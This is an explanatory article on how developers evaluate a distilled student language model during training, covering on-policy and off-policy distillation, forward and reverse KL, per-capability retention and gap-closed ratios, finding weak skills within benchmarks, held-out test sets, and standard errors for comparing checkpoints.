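# Using Evaluations to Find Where a Distilled Student Model Is Strong and Weak During Training

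## Distillation and the tests run during it

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, but the teacher can also be a model of the same size with extra training in one field, or an earlier copy of the student. The student learns some of the teacher's abilities faster than others, and it may get worse at things it could do before. Developers therefore test it repeatedly during training, while they can still make changes.

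### What the student imitates

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each token, it computes next-token probabilities, one for every entry in its vocabulary, which has 151,936 entries in the Qwen3 models. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07, with the remaining 0.03 spread over everything else. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call the text so far the prefix and a complete response a rollout. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a correct rollout on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

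Training changes the student's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the student saved at one of those steps. The starting student is the copy from before distillation began.

### The teacher writes, the student copies

In off-policy distillation, the training text comes from the teacher. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and often throws out the bad answers. At each position in an answer, the student computes next-token probabilities from the text before it, and the training step raises the probability of the token the teacher wrote there. A developer with access to the teacher's full probabilities can use those as the target, which also trains the student on how the teacher ranks the alternatives, but the text alone is enough. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek made its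 R1-Distill models by training small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its R1 model.

A student trained on the teacher's text practises only on prefixes the teacher produced. If it later makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the classical bound from imitation learning. If the student's error on the teacher's text is $\epsilon$, its total error over a response of $T$ tokens can grow as $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case. A response ten times as long can then have a hundred times the total error, which is a problem for models that reason over thousands of tokens.

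### The student writes, the teacher scores

On-policy distillation moves the practice onto the student's own text. The student writes a rollout. The teacher reads it and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have given that token at that point. Write $q$ for the teacher's probability and $p$ for the student's. In the common form of the method the token $y_t$ gets the score

$$A_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t).$$

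If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.06, the score is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and the training step makes that token less likely. A positive score makes a token more likely. The updated student then generates new rollouts, and the teacher scores them.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. It also shows a graded rollout for a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a small Qwen3 model, answered it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from what the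 student had already written.

### Forward and reverse KL

Both methods need a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it comes in two directions. For one prefix, summing over every token $a$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{Forward KL} = \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \qquad\quad \text{Reverse KL} = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

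Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student and teacher agree exactly. Forward KL averages the mismatch over the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, so it penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. The on-policy score above, averaged over tokens sampled from the student, equals the negative of the reverse KL.

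In an example with only two possible tokens, A and B, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The table shows the penalty under each measure as the student's probability for B falls.

| Student's probability of B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 2.26 | 0.22 |

As the student's probability of B approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL levels off at $\log(1/0.8)$, about 0.22.

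The pull back towards B is weaker still. Take the student's log-odds of B, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the one number that training can adjust. Forward KL pushes it up with force $q-p$. Reverse KL pushes with force

$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

and the factor $p$ at the front shrinks along with the student's own probability. At $p = 0.001$ the forces are 0.199 and 0.0055, a ratio of 36. At one in a million the ratio is about 16,000.

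Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested a case very close to this example with real models. They trained teachers to close a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, an error that the students initially made in at most one sample out of 808. All students trained on their own rollouts, and only the direction of the KL differed. After 42 steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. Reverse KL delays the error but doesn't guarantee that the student avoids it, because both measures reach their minimum only where the student matches the teacher. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students trained with reverse KL picked up the error.

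The slowness protected the student here, but it does harm when the rare token is the right one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* that training lowers the probability of a weak student's mistake but barely raises that of the correct token, which the student almost never produces. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student off-policy before running standard on-policy distillation. After 3,000 off-policy steps, on-policy distillation raised the student's average on three sets of competition mathematics from 45.9% to 49.3%. After only 1,000, it lowered the average from 36.5% to 34.8%. Many developers therefore train first on the teacher's text, so that the student has some chance of producing the right tokens, and then switch to the student's own rollouts.

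### How developers use distillation in 2026

The oldest use of distillation is to shrink a large model. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in October 2026, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a consumer device with 32 GB of memory. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, its frontier model, using several methods in turn. For the first 95% of initial training, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities over the 256 most likely tokens at each position. Later it trained on successful rollouts from Muse Spark, and after that on its own rollouts, which Muse Spark scored.

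A newer use of distillation is to merge several specialist models into one. According to Hugging Face, most leading labs adopted it this year because skills learned in one round of reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, tend to decay in the next. So the labs train a separate copy of the model for each field, then distil all the copies into a single student. These teachers are typically no bigger than the student. The clearest case is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, and a single student that learns from them on its own rollouts with reverse KL. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten such teachers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The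 type of task determines which teacher scores a rollout.

Developers also use distillation to restore behaviour that a model lost in later training, with an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the teacher. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in several rounds of reinforcement learning with different aims, and later rounds weakened some of what earlier rounds had taught. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a last stage of on-policy distillation in which the final checkpoints of those earlier rounds act as teachers, on prompts from each teacher's training set. Thinking Machines Lab used the same method on a model that had become worse at following instructions while it learned a company's documents.

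In all these cases, someone has to find out what the student has and hasn't learned from its teacher. A merged model is the hardest to judge by a single score because it has to match a different teacher in each field.

### The testing loop

At regular intervals during training, the developer saves a checkpoint, runs a fixed set of tests on it and compares the scores with those of the teacher and the starting student. Both comparisons are necessary. A score of 60 is modest progress if the starting student scored 50 and the teacher scored 90, but if the starting student scored 75, training has made the student worse. The developer then continues the run, changes something (the prompts, the teacher, the loss) or stops and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

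Because rollouts vary by chance, one attempt per problem is a poor measurement, and testers usually take many. Two summaries of these attempts recur throughout the literature. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of small Qwen3 students, defines them as p@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct, and p@n, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $n$ attempts. With $m$ problems and $c_i$ correct attempts on problem $i$,

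$$p@1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{c_i}{n}, \qquad p@n = \frac{\text{number of problems with } c_i \ge 1}{m}.$$

A student's p@1 and p@4 can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test of two problems with four attempts at each, the starting student might get two attempts right on one problem and one on the other, so its p@1 is 3/8 and its p@4 is 1. If it gets all four right on one problem and none on the other after distillation, its p@1 rises to 1/2 and its p@4 falls to 1/2.

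In matched comparisons of the two KL directions, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that the average single-attempt score (p@1) was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL, but the share of problems solved within many attempts was equal or lower. This difference matters if more training follows. In one pair of runs, the reverse-KL student began reinforcement learning at about 45% on a mathematics test and dropped to about 36%, while the forward-KL student began at about 40% and climbed to about 45%. A developer who looked only at p@1 at the end of distillation would have picked the reverse-KL student, which was the worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

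The choice of tests run during distillation can change which teacher or checkpoint looks best. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's engineers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics prompts, using either a 30-billion or a 235-billion-parameter teacher. On their main test, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, the student gained more than 39 points and ended at about the same level with either teacher. They also tracked GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions unrelated to the training prompts. That score held roughly steady with the smaller teacher but dropped by about 10% after step 40 with the larger one. The smaller teacher therefore looks better when the science scores are included, and anyone committed to the larger one has a reason to go back to the checkpoint from step 40.

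Sometimes the test curves are a reason to stop training. The experiments in *Solving Without Stopping* ran for 142 or 212 steps, with a test every 20 steps, and neither p@1 nor p@8 clearly changed in any of them after the first few steps.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) made adjusting the training in response to test results part of their method. They merged six specialists into one student over 164 steps and chose the best checkpoint using a validation set, which is a group of questions reserved for such decisions. They then identified capabilities where the student had made up less than half of the specialist's lead, and ran ten more steps with those specialists among the teachers. Their final scores came from a different set of benchmarks. This separation matters because the chosen checkpoint's high score on the validation set is partly due to luck.

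### Why the training loss cannot replace the tests

Running these tests takes extra computing time, whereas training already computes the loss at every step. The loss is the KL divergence between student and teacher, averaged over tokens. When it falls, the student agrees with the teacher more on average, but the average doesn't show which abilities have improved.

But the loss measures imitation on the training prompts one token at a time, while success at a task depends on the whole rollout. The student in the ice cube example could match its teacher at nearly every token and still get the answer wrong because of a few mistakes. A loss computed on mathematics prompts also doesn't show how well the student answers science questions. Even within a subject, Liang and colleagues found that some prompts reduce the loss faster than they add capability.

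Thinking Machines Lab is more optimistic and calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. Jia and colleagues saw an apparent counterexample when they computed reverse KL over only the teacher's most likely tokens. The student's choices narrowed abruptly until its output barely varied. It appeared to have converged, but its reasoning had become much worse. They explain this by saying that the student had found a way to keep the KL low without learning how the teacher reasons. Because they used a truncated version of reverse KL, their result does not quite refute the claim about the full version.

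In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained two student models of the same size with the same teacher. Training loss fell substantially for both, but only the DeepSeek model, which could already reason at length, became more accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got substantially worse on a standard mathematics test within 100 steps.

The Qwen student initially tended to give short answers, and training on the teacher's scores made it less likely to answer early. At fixed points where it could either answer or continue reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.07, well below the teacher's 0.30. Its responses therefore grew longer, and the longer text became incoherent. In the first 20 steps, its loss rose from 0.58 to 0.85, even though its agreement with the teacher on any fixed piece of text was increasing, because its new rollouts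 were harder to agree on. (In on-policy distillation, the losses at two checkpoints are averages over different text, so they should be compared with care.) The teacher's predictions became vague on these incoherent prefixes, and the loss fell as the student learned to match them. By step 100, when the student continued reasoning, only 8% of its continuations produced the answer, while the teacher reached a correct answer from the same points 60% of the time.

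## Comparing the student with its teacher one capability at a time

A capability profile lists the student's scores on each capability it needs, next to the scores of the teacher and the student before distillation. An average can't replace the profile, because a gain in mathematics can cancel out a loss in code.

### Building the profile

The developer begins by listing the capabilities to compare. For a general assistant, these might be mathematics, code and following instructions. For a narrow product, they are the tasks the product must do. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a 0.6-billion-parameter student that reads a news article and fills in a form with a short summary, a list of topics and five labels such as sentiment and urgency. Chaganti scored each label separately and scored the summary on eight yes-or-no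 checks. Across all eight checks, the student closed 58% of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's. It closed 92% of the gap on length but only 12% on faithfulness to the article. Faithfulness matters most because an invented claim misleads readers.

Each capability then needs at least one benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a way of grading the answers. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. LogiQA is meant to test logical reasoning, but *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on it depends mostly on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction. A developer who uses two benchmarks per capability can at least see when their results disagree. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested mathematics with the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions (30 problems each), code with two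 separate sets of LiveCodeBench problems (167 and 175), and instruction following with IFEval and IFBench.

The last step is to run the starting student, the teacher and each checkpoint with the same prompts, sampling temperature, number of attempts, grading program and limit on answer length. The length limit alone can affect scores more than the distillation does, because an answer counts as wrong if the model reaches the limit before giving it. Li and colleagues' starting student, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 57.7% on AIME 2025 with up to 16,384 tokens per answer and 45.5% with up to 8,192.

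The teacher also has to run in the same mode as the student. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer directly. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 0.857 on three mathematics tests with thinking and 0.595 without. A 4-billion-parameter student that trained and ran without thinking scored 0.549, which is 92% of the teacher's score in the same mode but only 64% of its score with thinking. The 64% reflects both what the student failed to learn and the teacher's gain from thinking.

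To tell whether distillation has harmed a student, evaluators need its score from before training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B on 100,000 solutions from a stronger model, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 67.1% to 58.1%. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also reports tasks on which students scored lower after distillation than before.

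### Retention and gap closed

Two ratios summarise each row of the profile. Write $s_0$ for the starting student's score, $s$ for the current checkpoint's and $t$ for the teacher's:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{s}{t} \qquad\quad \text{Gap closed} = \frac{s-s_0}{t-s_0}$$

A student that rises from 50 to 70 with a teacher at 80 has 87.5% retention, but it has closed only two thirds of the original 30-point gap. Retention counts what the student could do before training, so this student started at 62.5%. Gap closed starts at zero and turns negative if the student gets worse. If a student scores 60 and its teacher scores 90, retention is 67% wherever the student started, but gap closed is 25% if it started at 50 and −100% if it started at 75.

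The table shows both ratios for the students in *Solving Without Stopping*, using their average scores on three mathematics tests. The gap closed is calculated from the other columns.

| Student | Start | After distillation | Teacher | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, non-thinking | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.595 | 92% | 73% |
| 1.7B, non-thinking | 0.294 | 0.440 | 0.595 | 74% | 49% |
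| 0.6B, non-thinking | 0.048 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 55% | 51% |
| 4B, thinking | 0.532 | 0.651 | 0.857 | 76% | 37% |
| 1.7B, thinking | 0.358 | 0.392 | 0.857 | 46% | 7% |
| 0.6B, thinking | 0.238 | 0.294 | 0.857 | 34% | 9% |

The 1.7B student in thinking mode reaches 46% of its teacher's score, but it scored nearly that high before distillation began. In non-thinking mode, the 0.6B student is far behind the 1.7B student on retention but slightly ahead on gap closed. The 0.6B student started close to zero, and part of its gain came from learning to write its answer where the grader could find it.

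Retention is better for measuring how much quality a user loses by switching from the teacher to the student, while gap closed is better for judging the training. When the starting student is already good, retention also varies little between methods. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, merged three specialist teachers into one student. When a student has several specialist teachers, $t$ in each row is the score of the specialist in that field. Their starting student averaged 24.89, and the specialists, each in its own field, averaged 30.52. The trained student averaged 27.95 when every teacher had equal weight and 30.04 with their own method. Retention was 82% before training, 92% with equal weights and 98% with their method. Gap closed was 54.4% with equal weights and 91.5% with their method.

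The average share of the gap closed between student and teacher should be reported alongside the share for each capability. Sun and colleagues trained a student on prompts that combine several skills and closed 98.0% of the overall gap. By field, this works out to about 108% in mathematics, 98% in instruction following and 88% in code.

### When the teacher has little or no lead

Gap closed is the student's gain divided by the teacher's original lead, so a small measurement error can change it a lot when the lead is small. If the student gained 20 of 30 points, a one-point error in the teacher's score moves gap closed from 67% to 65% or 69%. If the student gained 2 of 3 points, the same error moves it from 67% to 50% or 100%.

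The share of the gap that a student closes is unreliable when the gap is small, as Li and colleagues found with their 4-billion-parameter models. At the 16,384-token limit, the mathematics teacher led the starting student by 2.06 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 4.53. The student it taught gained 1.69 points. That is 82% of the measured gap, but it would be 37% if the true lead were 4.53 points, and the ratio would be meaningless if the teacher had no lead. They therefore reported ratios only for the 8,192-token limit, where the teacher led by 12.86 points. Chaganti prints the change in points next to every ratio and flags the rows where the teacher and starting student are close. The ratio for one of Chaganti's labels, urgency, was above 100% because the reference labels were lopsided.

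A teacher can also be worse than the starting student, as the main experiment in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* clearly shows. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from Qwen3.5-9B, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. They then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of the original model for 80 steps, using the student's own rollouts. With the mathematics teacher, the scores at the 16,384-token limit were as follows.

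| Benchmark | Starting student | Mathematics teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 62.6 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| IFBench | 33.8 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
| Average | 57.1 | 58.2 | 58.1 |

The student's average score rose by one point, ending almost level with the teacher's. Most of the gain came from AIME 2026, and both code scores fell.

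The teacher's scores suggest why the student got worse at code. Training on mathematics had already lowered the teacher's code scores to 53.4 and 49.4, and the student ended within 0.3 points of each. So the distillation worked, but the student copied the teacher's weakness in code along with its strength in mathematics. More training with this teacher is unlikely to bring the student's code scores back, because the teacher's are no higher. The gap-closed formula gives 80% and 100% for the two code rows because the student's gain and the teacher's lead are both negative, so anyone who looked only at these ratios would mistake the decline for success.

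The student of the instruction-following teacher also got worse at code, but its scores suggest a different cause. The teacher scored 54.0 and 51.5 on the two code tests, close to the starting student's scores. After distillation, the student scored 52.1 and 49.2, lower than both the teacher and the starting student. If the drop is larger than sampling error, the student didn't inherit it from the teacher, and the things to check are the distillation prompts, the loss and the number of steps.

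In Sun and colleagues' experiments with SmolLM3-3B, the student's code score again moved towards that of its mathematics teacher, but this time it rose. The student started at 16.0 in code, the teacher scored 17.3, and a student that learned from that teacher alone reached 17.0. Whether teaching mathematics helps or harms code therefore depends on the particular teacher, so the developer has to test that teacher in every field.

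The three Qwen3.5 students also differed widely in how much of their teachers' specialities they learned. Averaged over the two benchmarks in the teacher's own field, the mathematics teacher's student closed 92% of the gap, the instruction-following teacher's student 60%, and the code teacher's student 51%. Yet the code teacher's student had the highest average over all six benchmarks, 58.5.

All of these results depend on the length limit. At 8,192 tokens, the student of the mathematics teacher gets better at code, rising from 45.0 to 48.1 on one test and from 42.2 to 44.6 on the other. The specialists had trained with an 8,192-token limit, so they probably learned to finish in fewer tokens and transferred this to their students, which helps most when the limit is low. Because the limit determines whether this student's code got worse or better, the limit to test at is the one that will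 apply when the student is in use.

### Finding weak skills inside one benchmark

A row such as "mathematics" can hide differences as large as those between rows. For example, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *EvalTree*).

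EvalTree finds such groups automatically. A language model first writes a short description of the skill each question needs, leaving out the question's details. A second model turns each description into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar descriptions getting similar vectors. A clustering algorithm uses the vectors to divide the questions into groups, then keeps dividing each group until only single questions remain. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the smaller groups inside it. This produces a tree with "mathematics" at the top and individual questions at the bottom, and evaluators can calculate any model's accuracy at every point in it.

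To find weaknesses, the method moves down from the top and tests whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below a threshold that the user chooses. If the threshold is 60%, a model that gets 9 of 20 questions right isn't flagged, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low about 13% of the time. For a score of 90 out of 200, which is also 45%, the probability is below 1 in 10,000. The method flags a group only if all its larger subgroups also fall short. If a model is weak in algebra as a whole but good at basic arithmetic operations, the search continues down to the part of algebra where it is weak.

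In distillation, it is better to base the threshold on the teacher's score. A group where the student scores 49% is a distillation weakness only if the teacher does clearly better there. The developer can build the tree once, score the starting student, the teacher and each checkpoint on it, and calculate retention and gap closed for every group that is large enough. Small groups give unreliable scores, as Zhang and colleagues warn about their own skill profiles. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 100 groups are exactly at the threshold, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about five of them. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this, so users have to allow for it when they set the threshold.

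*COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that EvalTree's group names are too general to show exactly what a model is bad at. Its method builds the tree from the bottom up. It pairs the two most similar prompts, asks a language model to state only what both request, then pairs those statements and repeats. On 256 user requests from the WildBench benchmark, the score for how much of a group's description holds for the prompts inside it was 41.7, compared with 22.6 for EvalTree. The score for how much of a prompt's important content the description keeps was 39.1, compared with 16.3. A language model did the scoring, and neither of the new scores is high, so a developer should still read some of the questions in a group before acting on its name. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) also found EvalTree's groups coarse when it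 examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, a distilled student. It looks for weak concepts in the model's internal representations instead of grouping questions.

A harder problem is that many questions need more than one skill. *SkillEval* (2026) marks each question with every skill it tests and pools questions from several benchmarks. One example, a puzzle about people trading books, requires following a sequence of events and tracking who holds which object. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 22% to 33% for models with only one. If a student fails this puzzle, a tree that files it under "tracking objects" may attribute the failure to the wrong skill. *Beyond Scores* (2026) addresses this with a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates 35 mathematical abilities together, based on which questions each of 41 models got right, and then checks whether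 the estimates predict results on held-out questions.

Another way is to read the wrong answers. In He, Panigrahi and colleagues' *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), a scoring model picks out the questions a student handles badly, and GPT-4o-mini then reads the student's attempts and lists the missing skills. Small models already trained heavily on MATH still lacked basic skills such as elementary algebra. The topic of a failed question would not have revealed this, since a student can fail a geometry problem by mishandling an equation. The method depends on how accurately GPT-4o-mini identifies the missing skills.

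The most detailed profile has one row per question. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) describes sampling eight responses to each training problem from the teacher and eight from the student before distillation begins. On some problems only the teacher ever succeeds, so the student has to discover something new. On others the student succeeds too but less often, so it needs to become more reliable. On the rest, either the student does better than its teacher or the two are level, often because both fail. A student that fails all eight attempts may still be able to solve the problem occasionally.

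### The monitoring suite and the held-out test

Developers act on these profiles during training, so the scores that guide their decisions are unsuitable for the final report. Those scores come from the monitoring suite, a small fixed set of tests. The published scores should come from a held-out test that plays no part in any of those decisions.

One reason to use different questions for choosing a checkpoint or finding weak skills than for measuring the result is that luck affects which scores are highest and lowest. If ten checkpoints all have a true score of 60, and the test's independent random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will score about 63 on average. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its ability by about 3 points on average. A search for weak skills has the same bias in the other direction. The lowest-scoring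 groups of questions are there partly through bad luck, so their scores tend to improve on new questions even if the student hasn't changed. Zeng and colleagues therefore find weaknesses on one part of a benchmark and check them on another. He and colleagues divided the 5,000 test questions of MATH in the same way, using 1,000 to diagnose missing skills and 4,000 to measure the result.

Splitting one benchmark protects against luck, but not against training that suits the benchmark's style. Each time a developer keeps a change because it raised the MATH score, the student becomes slightly more tuned to MATH-style questions. A different benchmark for the same capability can expose this. *Tulu 3* (2024), on training a family of open models, describes a development suite and a separate unseen suite. When the developers finally ran earlier checkpoints on the unseen suite, most of their decisions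 held up, but the mathematics results indicated some overfitting to MATH. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with 43 tasks in its evaluation collection and four held-out benchmarks, each matching a broad capability the developers wanted to improve.

Distillation studies vary in how strictly they separate the tests used during training from those used in the final evaluation. *Solving Without Stopping* used AIME 2025 and AMC23, another mathematics competition, during training, and used AMC23 again in the final evaluation. The final AMC23 score is therefore weaker evidence than the score on AIME 2026, which the researchers used only at the end. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the last checkpoint of each of five training runs, whatever its score, but this meant they couldn't choose an earlier checkpoint even if it was better.

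Li and colleagues chose their method for merging teachers using an older model family and its own development tests, then applied it unchanged to Qwen3.5. But they had planned to report results at a limit of 8,192 tokens, and moved the 16,384-token results into the main tables after seeing both. They disclose this and print both sets in full, which matters here because the code scores of the student distilled from the mathematics teacher fall at one limit and rise at the other.

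## When a change between two checkpoints is real

Suppose a student solves 20 of 30 contest problems at step 100 and 22 at step 120. Its score has risen from 67% to 73%, but on a second try the later checkpoint might solve only 19, and the earlier one might score higher on a different contest. A developer who acts on every change of this size will mostly be reacting to chance.

### The error on a single score

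Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of the student's accuracy on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. For a student that answers $n$ questions once each and gets a share $p$ of them right,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

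On a 30-problem contest with $p = 0.7$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 30} = 0.084$, or about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 54% to 86%, though it is only approximate with so few problems. If two checkpoints are tested on different contests, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 12 points, so the gap must be at least 23 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so reducing it to 1 point for a single score takes 2,100 problems.

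The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. For one model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage.

Repeated attempts at the same problem cause the same trouble. A student that makes 32 attempts at each of 30 problems produces 960 answers, and putting $n = 960$ into the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. That is far too small because the student has faced only 30 problems. Mistakes like these are common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found this year that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

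### More attempts or more problems

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not others. If $x$ is the student's chance of solving a given problem and it makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ problems, then

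$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the data noise, which depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty and does not change with more attempts. The second is the prediction noise, which more attempts can reduce almost to zero.

The size of each term depends on how $x$ varies across problems. Wang found that a particular U-shaped distribution fits real models well. A model with this distribution solves many problems almost always and many others almost never. The two terms are then equal when the model makes one attempt per problem. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a student with this distribution and a true accuracy of 70%.

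| Problems | 1 attempt each | 4 attempts | 32 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 120 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 480 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Four attempts at each of 30 problems and one attempt at each of 120 problems both require 120 answers, but the standard error is 6.6 points with 30 problems and 4.2 with 120. For measuring a single checkpoint, new problems are therefore a better use of computing time than repeated attempts, but a contest such as AIME adds only 30 a year.

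Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which some testers do to make results more repeatable. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which removes prediction noise but can increase data noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero each answer becomes either certainly right or certainly wrong, which triples the data noise variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, and it means the developer measures a setting that users may never use.

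Data noise, the variation in scores that comes from which questions are on the test, is easy to overlook during training because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A training curve therefore shows prediction noise but not data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers, one right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. The second model leads by two however often the developer reruns the test. But if the questions each model gets right are random, each score would vary by about 5 on a new set of 100, and the lead could easily reverse.

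### Comparing checkpoints on the same questions

Two checkpoints from one run usually succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. If both take the same test, the developer can subtract their results question by question, and much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. The variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B),$$

so the more closely the two sets of results agree, the smaller the error.

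For example, suppose checkpoint A gets 300 of 500 questions right (60%) and checkpoint B gets 320 (64%). If the two scores are treated as independent, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the checkpoints differ on only 60 questions, of which B alone solved 40 and A alone solved 20. The paired standard error is 1.5 points, and the gap is 2.6 times that. A fair coin tossed 60 times would give a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

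Pairing can detect even smaller differences when models attempt each question several times. Wang calculated that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the comparison is unpaired and uses single attempts. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

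Extra attempts help more in comparing two similar checkpoints than in measuring one, because pairing removes much of the data noise and more attempts can reduce most of what remains. In a pair of training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Wang found that the data noise in the difference was about a sixth of the prediction noise. If the same ratio held for the 30-problem contest, 36 attempts per problem would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 2 points. The contest would still be a poor measure of the student's accuracy on other problems, but it could detect a change of about 4 points between neighbouring checkpoints.

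The same two runs from one checkpoint show how much the analysis matters. On an ordinary plot of the scores, one run was ahead at every step. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not significant. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging requires no new tests if those checkpoints have already been tested, but it blurs a sudden drop.

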